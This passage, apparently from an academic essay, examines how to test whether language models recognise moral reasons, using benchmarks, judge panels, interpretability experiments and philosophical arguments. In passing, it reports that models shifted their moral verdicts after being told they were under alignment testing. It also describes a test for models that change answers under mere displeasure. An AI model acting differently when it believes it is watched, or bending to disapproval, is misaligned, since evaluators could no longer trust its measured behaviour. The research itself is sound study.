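Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the difference in style by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. People then rated GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two, they still chose GPT-4's 57 percent of the time, so style probably doesn't fully explain the preference. The panel of academics and clergy chose GPT-4's advice 55.5 percent of the time but was too small to rule out an even split.

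A rating of one answer shows little about a pattern, even if the advice is excellent. Someone might admire a model's explanation of why Nadia should stay with a man who has sprained his ankle without suspecting that the same model would advise her to leave a man with a broken leg.

Judges of a pattern shouldn't know whether it came from a model or a person, because knowing the source can also affect their judgment. In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues found that 53.2 percent of participants preferred the human's advice when they knew who had written what, and 46.3 percent when they didn't.

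### Moral philosophers

Experts can specify what a good answer should contain before they read any answers. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed each set. The weights run from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically detrimental. In effect, the score is

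score = 100 × (weight of the criteria satisfied) / (weight of all the criteria),

where every weight counts as positive and an answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. Suppose Nadia's case had three criteria: noticing that nobody else can help (+3), noticing that her friend is waiting (+2), and advising her to abandon a badly injured man (−3). An answer that noticed only the lack of other help and gave no such advice would score 100 × 6/8 = 75.

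The researchers used a language model to check the written reasoning of 14 models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models satisfied 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 percent of those about weighing considerations against one another. (The paper's running text gives 41.5 percent for the latter, but its figures for the individual models average 47.9.)

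The criteria don't seem to favor one verdict over another. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A tester wants this because a judge should assess whether reasoning makes sense without having to agree with its conclusion. But even good answers by philosophers can score well below the maximum, so a middling score doesn't prove that a model reasons badly.

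Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, blame much of the shortfall on the benchmark's criteria. They had GPT-5.4 find criteria that were too specific by the benchmark's own rules and propose new wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the proposals. The revisions changed 44 percent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

The new criteria may be fairer, but they may also be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on them, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.6 with 90.2. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write their own criteria, the criteria from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of what the philosophers had included. Those from Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, covered 81.2 percent, which suggests either that moral knowledge is widespread among models or that the model checking the criteria counted matches too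 loosely. People would have to rewrite and check a sample of the criteria to find out which.

Under either wording, these criteria apply to one answer at a time. To find a reversal, philosophers would have to compare a model's verdicts on many related scenarios.

### Other models

Language models are tempting judges because they are cheap and don't get bored. On narrow tasks they can agree with people fairly well. The *MoReBench* researchers had two experts check whether answers met the criteria, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

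κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If each judge calls 90 percent of patterns sensible at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time, but κ will be 0. The two experts reached a κ of 0.75. GPT-oss-120b, the model that did the scoring, had an F1 score of at least 76 out of 100 against one expert's labels for every group of answers. F1 falls with both missed criteria and false alarms.

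Deciding whether an answer mentions a waiting friend is much easier than deciding whether a whole pattern is intelligible. A model judge may also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often matched the majority's verdict but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promises. Such a judge could approve a model's present verdicts and still misjudge which new ones would make sense.

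Model judges also mark down answers that express uncertainty, while people do not, according to work summarized in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). A model that expressed doubt about a close moral case might therefore lose points for it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports earlier findings that fake references and elaborate formatting sway both human and model judges, so replacing the models with people wouldn't remove every problem.

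Adding model judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges each err 20 percent of the time, their majority errs about 6 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20 percent when they all err on the same cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a shared error that high agreement among the judges would have concealed. Model judges' ratings of another model's behavior tended to match what that model had said about itself, while people's ratings of the same behavior did not.

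The model under test is also not an especially good judge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models predict their own behavior, covering nine kinds of behavior. Even with the most favorable way of asking, the models' predictions were less accurate than predictions made by averaging the measured behavior of *other* models, and those averages had a correlation of only 0.37 with what the models did.

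### Judges in more than one language

A panel that reads only English misses part of a multilingual model's behavior. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open-weight models on the same moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and their verdicts differed substantially between languages. The models' English answers generally matched people's judgments best, even when those judgments came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of the other languages.

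A tester can't assume that a model asked in Chinese will give answers that reflect the moral outlook of Chinese speakers. For the same reason, a model told to judge in Hindi is a poor substitute for Hindi speakers.

The language in which a model writes its reasons may affect its verdicts more than the language of the dilemma. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the two separately in English and Chinese. The reasoning language accounted for about twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the dilemma's language. A tester should therefore treat both as part of the mechanism and keep them fixed within a test. She can then repeat the test in each language, with judges who speak it.

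### A judging protocol

The evidence favors showing judges a model's verdicts before they see anything it has written in its own defense. A workable protocol could go like this:

1. The tester recruits ordinary people and moral philosophers in each language, and reports any model judges separately.
2. Each judge sees the verdict probabilities for 40 scenarios, without the model's name or explanations.
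3. She chooses ten more scenarios, since Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer can follow up on a suspicion.
4. She gives her own verdicts on 20 new scenarios, then predicts the model's verdict probabilities.
5. Only then does she say whether the pattern makes sense, and what values or beliefs would explain it.
6. She reads some of the model's explanations and repeats the last two steps with other scenarios.

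Comparing the two rounds of predictions shows whether the explanations informed the judge or only made her more confident. Her own verdicts matter because, if she assumes that the model agrees with her and it does, she can predict its verdicts without having learned anything about it.

To check the judges, the tester should also show them a thoughtful person's pattern and a copy of it with the verdicts shuffled among the scenarios. If a judge finds the shuffled pattern as sensible as the original, her opinion of the model is weak evidence.

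A statistical predictor, such as the weighted sum in the reasons profile, gets the same 50 scenarios as each judge and predicts the same 20. It may be hard to beat. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that more capable models are more coherent across settings, so a statistical model needs less information about each setting to predict their decisions. The average verdict of other models is a second comparison. The table gives invented results for the orderly Model A, the erratic Model B, and Model E, which lets an unwanted count delay help for an injured man. The middle columns show the average prediction error in percentage points.

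| Model | Judges | Statistical predictor | Average of other models | Judges who think the pattern makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 10 | 95% |
| B | 31 | 30 | 33 | 10% |
| E | 34 | 6 | 38 | 5% |

The judges predict Model A well, but so does the average of other models' answers, so the judges may only know how models usually answer. Nobody can predict Model B. The predictor finds a pattern in Model E's answers that the judges miss. If the judges ever did clearly better than the predictor, it would probably be because they had noticed a consideration missing from its list, such as that a heavy beam takes two people to lift.

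### When the judges disagree

The tester should report kappa for the judges' opinions on whether a pattern makes sense, and the typical gap between their predictions. Averaging their answers would make an unsure panel look the same as a divided one.

If the predictions differ widely, the judges have probably not seen enough cases, or there is no pattern to find. Showing the judges more scenarios should make their predictions converge if they had seen too few, but not if there is no pattern. The tester can also show some judges the same set again after a few weeks to identify those who contradict their earlier answers and are therefore unreliable, whatever the model is like.

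Judges may instead make nearly the same predictions but disagree about whether the pattern makes sense. Suppose a model gives great weight to a father's wishes when his adult daughter chooses a career. All the judges can see this, but some find it natural and others find it baffling. They disagree about what counts as intelligible, so more data about the model won't settle the matter. The tester should report the division and how it relates to the judges' language, age or religion. Low agreement among people also makes a model judge look better than it is, because it can easily match people as well as they match one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work showing that uncertain human labels can have this effect.

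Judges who can predict a model's answers still have to ask whether the pattern in them makes sense, as the case of the nurse and the chewing gum showed. Kilov and colleagues make a related point about mathematics, where a system could predict people's answers perfectly, including their mistakes, without being competent itself. If the judges worked out that Model E's answers favor finishing counts, their average error might fall from 34 points to 8, but they would have no better reason to let the phone keep counting.

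A judge can also find a pattern reasonable without being able to predict it. If Nadia's friend will lose his job unless she comes, and the stranger has a sprained ankle, a wise person might decide either way. Her other friends may be unable to guess her choice but fully understand it once she has made it.

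## Whether an orderly pattern shows recognition or imitation

Suppose Model A has passed every check so far. Its approval of Nadia's broken promise rises with the severity of the stranger's injury, the color of his jacket makes no difference, and judges in several languages find its verdicts sensible. The obvious explanation is that the model can recognize moral reasons, but it might also produce this pattern by imitating people who do.

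In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues call the difficulty of telling recognition from imitation the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence more loosely, as the ability to act according to moral principles, which a person could do out of habit or luck. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgments. By Haas and colleagues' definition, a match shows only moral performance.

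The strength of the inference from pattern to capacity depends on how well imitation would explain the same pattern:

odds of recognition after the test = odds before × P(pattern | recognition) / P(pattern | imitation)

Suppose a tester starts with even odds that a model recognizes moral reasons rather than imitating recognition, and thinks that a model that recognized them would produce an orderly pattern 80 percent of the time. If an imitator would produce the pattern just as often, seeing it leaves the odds even, however orderly it is. If an imitator would produce it only 10 percent of the time, seeing it raises the odds of recognition to eight to one. The tester should therefore look for scenarios in which imitation would probably fail.

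### Remembered cases

The simplest form of imitation is repeating answers one has seen. Language models have learned from many discussions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A model that recommends diverting the trolley may just be repeating the most common answer. To find out, the tester can keep the familiar wording but add that the five people on the track died an hour ago. If the model still recommends diverting the trolley, it is probably repeating the common answer.

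Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. The altered trolley problem would be a simple adversarial evaluation, because a model that is only imitating would have a good chance of failing it.

New stories help because no stored answer fits them, but a story may be new only in its details. Nadia's sofa and cyclist are invented, yet the philosopher W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that you may break a promise to meet a friend in order to help the victims of an accident, and ethics students have written about his example ever since. A model could match Nadia's case to Ross's and approve. Matching would help less with the whole graded series, since Ross didn't say whether a sprained ankle is enough to justify breaking the promise.

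The tester can make a case more deeply novel by inventing the facts that make something a reason. Suppose that on one imaginary island, the sound of whistling gives people a burning pain in their ears, while on another, people have that pain all day and whistling relieves it. The tester asks the model whether it is all right to whistle on the dock of each island. Ordinary text doesn't connect whistling with this kind of pain, so an answer from memory would be much the same for both islands. A model that objects on the first island, objects more strongly the longer the pain lasts, and approves on the second must be using the invented facts.

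Even then, the model learned from human text that pain counts against an act. But people also learn much of their morality from other people, so this doesn't make the model's verdicts imitation. The islands show only that the model did not learn each verdict separately. An outsider also can't search the training data of most commercial models, and a scenario may enter that data once she publishes it, so she should keep some of her scenarios private.

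A subtler imitator would work out what a decent person would say about the islands and then say it. To get new cases right, it would have to track what decent people count as reasons, and it is hard to say how this differs from recognizing those reasons.

If a model makes the same moral mistakes as people, that is weak evidence that it merely imitates them. In Hosseini and colleagues' kidney study, people and models alike held a smoker less responsible for his organ failure if he quit when it was already too late to prevent it. An imitator would be expected to copy this mistake, but the people who made it presumably do recognize moral reasons.

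### Learned rhetoric

A model might also learn how thoughtful people talk about morality without learning to judge as they do. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this "moral ventriloquism" in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They gave 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, six well-known dilemmas. One was the Heinz dilemma, which asks whether a man may steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The models answered each dilemma several times under three kinds of prompt, giving more than 600 responses in total.

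Other language models then sorted the responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages, people reason about punishment and self-interest. At the middle stages they appeal to social expectations and rules, and at the highest to abstract principles. The judges put 86 percent of the responses in the top two stages, where Kasat and colleagues place only about 20 percent of human reasoning.

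Some models gave high-stage justifications but chose actions that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Across all the models, however, justification and choice were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, not their choices, so a mismatch of this kind is not necessarily a contradiction. A person at any stage can defend or oppose stealing the drug. To assign a stage to the choice itself, a researcher has to assume which choice suits which kind of reasoning. A more direct check would be to show a reader the model's justification without its choice and ask which action the justification supports.

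Kasat and colleagues also report that the models gave "logically indistinguishable responses" to different dilemmas. The average stage was 5.61 for the trolley problem and 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food, with the other four in between. The stage hardly changed, but the verdicts may still have differed, just as a judge may appeal to the constitution in every case and still decide each one on its facts.

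Their main statistic for this claim, an intraclass correlation above 0.90, is weaker evidence than the averages. The version they name measures whether the models keep their positions relative to one another across dilemmas. If every model scored a full stage higher on one dilemma than on another, the correlation could still be perfect.

The developmental scale is a poor fit for models because Kohlberg devised it to describe how people's reasoning changes as they grow up. A model doesn't grow up, and it learns from text that includes a great deal of moral philosophy, so there is little reason to expect it to pass through the stages or end at the one typical of adults. A third of the prompts also included an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher.

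Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because developers reward much the same language that Kohlberg's top stages describe. In response, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which they say used fewer moral terms and scored lower. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 averaged by Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size.

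Learned rhetoric could explain why a model writes impressively about Nadia's duty to the stranger. It explains much less well why the model's verdict probability rises as the injury changes from a scraped palm to a broken leg, since the model could use the same phrases for every injury. Still, if a model writes out its reasoning, those phrases may influence its verdict. Kasat and colleagues suggest dilemmas in which the more prestigious-sounding answer is wrong. Nadia's friend could send a message about the sanctity of promises and the dignity of persons that doesn't say why he needs the sofa moved. If the message makes a model less willing to approve of her staying with a bleeding man, the rhetoric is affecting its judgment.

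### Inside the model

Imitation and recognition might look alike in a model's answers but differ in how the model produces them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a psychological theory that divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

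As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. Yu and colleagues recorded these numbers for short stories about each concern. For care, they calculated

v = (average activity for stories about care) − (average activity for the other stories)

and scaled the result to a standard length. The direction *v* represents what is distinctive about the model's activity when a story concerns care. Reading such information from a model's activity is called decoding. To see whether the direction meant anything outside their own stories, the researchers checked whether it also picked out Reddit posts that people had labeled as being about care.

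They report that the models distinguished the five concerns in line with human judgments. The distinctions were present after pretraining, and post-training changed some of them. These results count against the idea that models have only a loose collection of moral phrases.

But decoding shows what information a model contains, not how the model uses it. For example, a researcher might be able to read the severity of the stranger's injury from Model D's internal activity, even though the model gives nearly the same verdicts however badly he is hurt.

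Altering the activity is a better test of use. Yu and colleagues replaced a model's activity *h* with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. They report predictable shifts in the models' moral outputs, so these directions can affect what a model says. The push might not resemble anything that happens in normal use, though. The direction for care may also stand partly for a *topic*, such as illness or cruelty, and a model pushed toward a topic will naturally say more about it. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem in part of the study by comparing moral stories with similar stories about breaches of social norms.

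Adding a signal to a model can change its behavior without showing that the model normally relies on that signal. Removing the signal tests whether it does. When Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged the signal for the category "moral", the models' preferences changed little. This doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues, because a model might respond to suffering without making much use of the fact that suffering is a moral matter.

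To test one reason, a researcher would copy only the signal for the severity of the injury from the version of Nadia's story where the man is bleeding heavily into the version where he has scraped his palms. If Model A's approval then climbs from 0.04 to about 0.98, that signal carries the injury's influence on approval. If erasing the signal stops approval from depending on the injury, the signal is also necessary for that influence. Together, these results would make it very unlikely that the model was reciting a remembered answer. They would not rule out the imitator that works out what decent people would say, because its answer also depends on how badly the man is hurt.

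### Patterns and actual responses

Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, raises a different kind of objection that would apply even to a perfect pattern in a human being. He argues that whether someone responds to a reason depends on what actually explains her action and can't be determined by facts about what she would do in other cases.

One of his arguments concerns what he calls a guardian angel, who does nothing in the actual case but would step in if circumstances were slightly different. A commercial chatbot could have something similar if its operator added a filter that replaces any bad verdict with a good one. Suppose the model approves of Nadia's choice only because the stranger's jacket is red. The verdict happens to be right, so the filter leaves it alone. If the jacket had been blue, the model would have given the wrong verdict and the filter would have corrected it. The chatbot's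 verdicts therefore follow the injury in every scenario, even though the model did not respond to the injury when it approved of Nadia's choice.

Heering also describes Razvan, who is generally good at judging whether his partner is faithful. But when his partner smiles and tilts their head while talking to another man, jealousy keeps Razvan from seeing any evidence of fidelity. One day this happens, and he decides to end the relationship. Like Tony, who can't see your pain as a reason not to slap you, Razvan recognizes an understandable pattern of reasons but misses the relevant ones.

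Fischer and Ravizza might reply that a different mechanism, jealousy, produced Razvan's decision. Heering thinks this reply begs the question if the only evidence for a separate mechanism is that Razvan failed to respond. Narrowing the mechanism doesn't help either, because however narrowly we describe a capacity, it could still fail in some cases. If we assess only Razvan's capacity to judge partners who smile and tilt their heads, we can imagine a second Razvan who judges those cases well unless the other man has a moustache.

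Heering holds that people respond to a reason when they exercise their capacity to do so and the reason explains their action in the right way. This is a serious challenge to any theory on which responding to reasons *consists in* a pattern of possible actions. The test requires only that the pattern be evidence of a capacity. You can learn from many conversations that a friend speaks Danish, even if in one of them she might be repeating a sentence she doesn't understand.

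Heering's cases limit what the tester can conclude about any single verdict. The pattern in Model A's answers may show that it can recognize an injury as a reason, but not that the injury produced its answer to question 412. To show that, she would need evidence about how the model arrived at that answer, such as the effect of erasing the injury signal during that run. She should also collect verdicts with any filter switched off, or say that she is assessing the model and its filter together.

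### Sampling, choosing and the right dispositions

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that transformer-based models, which include most current language models, can't be morally responsible. In Keshet's view, a responsible agent commits itself to what it does. Its thoughts must mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and Keshet thinks a model's sentences get their meaning from people too. The same prompt may produce different verdicts on different runs, but Keshet doesn't count this as choosing between verdicts, because the model draws its tokens at random.

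Keshet is right about the random draw, but the test measures whether moral reasons change the probabilities behind it. They could do so even if nobody would call the draw a choice. Responsibility also requires that a model own its verdicts, but that is a separate condition.

Another of Keshet's claims does conflict with the test. Keshet replies to compatibilists such as Fischer and Ravizza that models don't recognize reasons as reasons because statistical correlations govern their behavior. This assumes that a process can't be both statistical and responsive to reasons. A complete description of a person's neurons wouldn't mention reasons either, and Keshet allows that genuine meaning may have a physical basis. Keshet therefore needs to explain why neurons can support the recognition of reasons but learned correlations can't.

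Part of Keshet's explanation is that models learn to predict human text and never sample their own outputs during training. That describes pretraining, but many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and the developers adjust its weights according to how well those answers score. This removes one of the contrasts the argument relies on, though it doesn't show that models understand anything.

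Keshet also objects that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Anyone who approves of Nadia's choice also holds both positions, and can reconcile them by pointing to the injured man. A tester can find out whether a model can reconcile them too.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, defends nearly the opposite position. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Porter argues that a system has a degree of free will if it can weigh options, keep its decisions in line with its values and revise them in response to new information, even if it isn't conscious.

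Porter gave four models, all now old, a dilemma about a self-driving car that must sacrifice either its passenger or two pedestrians. Each model rated the outcomes from −100 to 100 and chose one. Porter then made the passenger the model's "mother", added more pedestrians, and had imaginary friends judge the model's decision. Finally, the models had to look for inconsistencies in their answers. Porter reports that the models adjusted their choices and takes this as evidence of limited moral agency.

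The experiment is very easy to pass. By Porter's criterion, a model would fail if its decisions stayed the same throughout, so the erratic Model B would do well. A friend's disapproval is not clearly a moral reason, and a model that changes its verdict in response may be yielding to social pressure rather than judging well. The models were also role-playing, because the scenario involved a mother and no model has one.

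The functional view doesn't depend on this experiment. In its strongest form, it holds that recognizing a reason is just having the right dispositions, so a complete enough pattern would be recognition, not just evidence of it, even in an imitator.

Coetsee offers a counterexample in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*. Silas, a psychopath, sees Benvolio in pain after a punch. Benvolio's pain makes Silas feel itchy, so he tries to stop the fight. Coetsee supposes that Silas has all the dispositions of an ordinary moral person but the wrong feelings. Silas notices everything his cousin Juliet would notice and helps as quickly as she would. Coetsee thinks Silas still doesn't appreciate Benvolio's pain as a moral reason, because he never experiences it as having the authority to call on him to help.

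An ordinary Silas helps Benvolio only to relieve his own itch. We could show this by giving him a cream for the itch, since he would then lose interest in Benvolio. To match Juliet in every respect, Coetsee's Silas would have to keep helping after the itch had gone. That would make it less obvious that he is only seeking relief, or that he is missing anything important about Benvolio's pain.

If Coetsee is right, no set of verdicts can show that a model appreciates moral reasons unless we also know that it has experiences of the right kind. This condition is stricter than Fischer and Ravizza's. But Coetsee grants that appreciating a moral reason may *require* the right dispositions, so failing the test could still be evidence that a model doesn't appreciate moral reasons.

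### Being held to account

The tester puts each question to the model in a new conversation, where nobody objects to its earlier answers. This makes the results easier to interpret, but Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit would say it leaves out something important. On their view, people can respond to reasons partly because they are sensitive to the expectations of others, who may see some reasons more clearly than they do.

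Suppose a man keeps interrupting a quiet colleague at meetings and doesn't notice until she gets angry with him. Her anger shows him a reason he had missed, and after a few such meetings he begins to see it for himself. McGeer argues in *Scaffolding agency* that feelings like her resentment are essential to responsible agency. They help him develop and maintain his capacity to recognize such reasons, rather than only responding to a capacity he already has in full.

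A language model receives something like this during post-training, when people or other models rate its answers. After that, its weights usually stay fixed while people use it. A user may persuade the model that it has overlooked a reason, but unlike the man at the meetings, it will not keep the correction for the next user unless the operator stores the exchange.

McGeer's view suggests an additional test. After the model gives a verdict, the tester either names a relevant reason that the model missed or says only that she is disappointed. If the model changes its verdict 70 percent of the time when she names a reason and 65 percent when she only expresses disappointment, it is responding mainly to displeasure. If the figures are 70 and 5 percent, it is responding mainly to the reason. She can then present a new story in the same conversation to see whether the model applies what it has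 just learned.

Even a good result might not satisfy McGeer. A passage quoted in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023) requires susceptibility to others' reactions "experienced as a form of moral address". A model could revise its verdicts for excellent reasons without experiencing anything as addressed to it. On the other hand, a model that did badly alone but well when people challenged it would have more of the capacity than the verdicts it reached alone suggested. McGeer and Pettit hold that this is also true of many people.

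### One mechanism or many

So far, the tester has treated a model with a particular system prompt as one mechanism, but the same weights can produce the verdicts of a cautious lawyer, a blunt friend or a villain in a play. Testing one role reveals little about the others if each is a separate mechanism. But if all the roles belong to one mechanism, its verdicts may look very disordered once someone asks it to play a villain.

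Adding "please" to a prompt hardly creates a new mechanism. If every small change did, a pattern could never extend beyond a single prompt, which is much like the trouble with Razvan and the moustache. But treating all the roles as one mechanism would be like counting an actor's lines as his own opinions.

Heering quotes a related worry from Michael McKenna about computers and cars. Part of a complex system may be designed to shut down so that another part can take over. For example, a computer about to lose power will interrupt one program to protect its files. If we assume that the first program keeps running and ask how well it deals with power cuts, we underestimate the computer. Similarly, a model playing a villain may be able to drop the role when a user seems to be in real danger. A tester who required it to stay in character would miss this ability.

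The tester can compare the reasons profiles that the same model produces under different prompts. The table shows invented weights for the reasons in Nadia's case, and the cosine similarity between each profile and the one produced without a role.

| Role | Serious injury | Another helper | Friend's job at risk | Red jacket | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0 | 1 |
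| Cautious lawyer | 2.7 | −1.4 | −2.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Villain | −2.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Fashion snob | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 0.15 |

When the model plays the lawyer, it weighs the considerations almost exactly as it does without a role. It might approve less often overall, because a cautious person sets a higher threshold, but the same reasons affect its answers. It would be natural to attribute both patterns of answers to one mechanism.

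The villain's weights are nearly the reverse. He disapproves of Nadia's staying when the injury is serious, and minds less when somebody else is already helping. To reverse the judgments this consistently, the model has to identify the same features and then flip their weights. The villain more plausibly shares the model's ability to detect reasons than has a separate and equally good one. The fashion snob's profile gives no evidence of this ability, because hardly anything but the jacket affects his judgments.

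Many real models changed their profiles when Chupilkin added one sentence to the prompt about being tested for alignment, without any instruction to play a character. A tester therefore can't assume that a model's ordinary profile will stay the same after even a small change to the prompt.

Similar profiles don't prove a single mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce similar profiles. A researcher could look for internal evidence by copying the model's signal for a serious injury from a run without a role into a run where it plays the villain and the man has only scraped his palms. If the villain then disapproves more strongly of Nadia's staying, the two runs probably share the part that detects the injury and differ in how they use that information.
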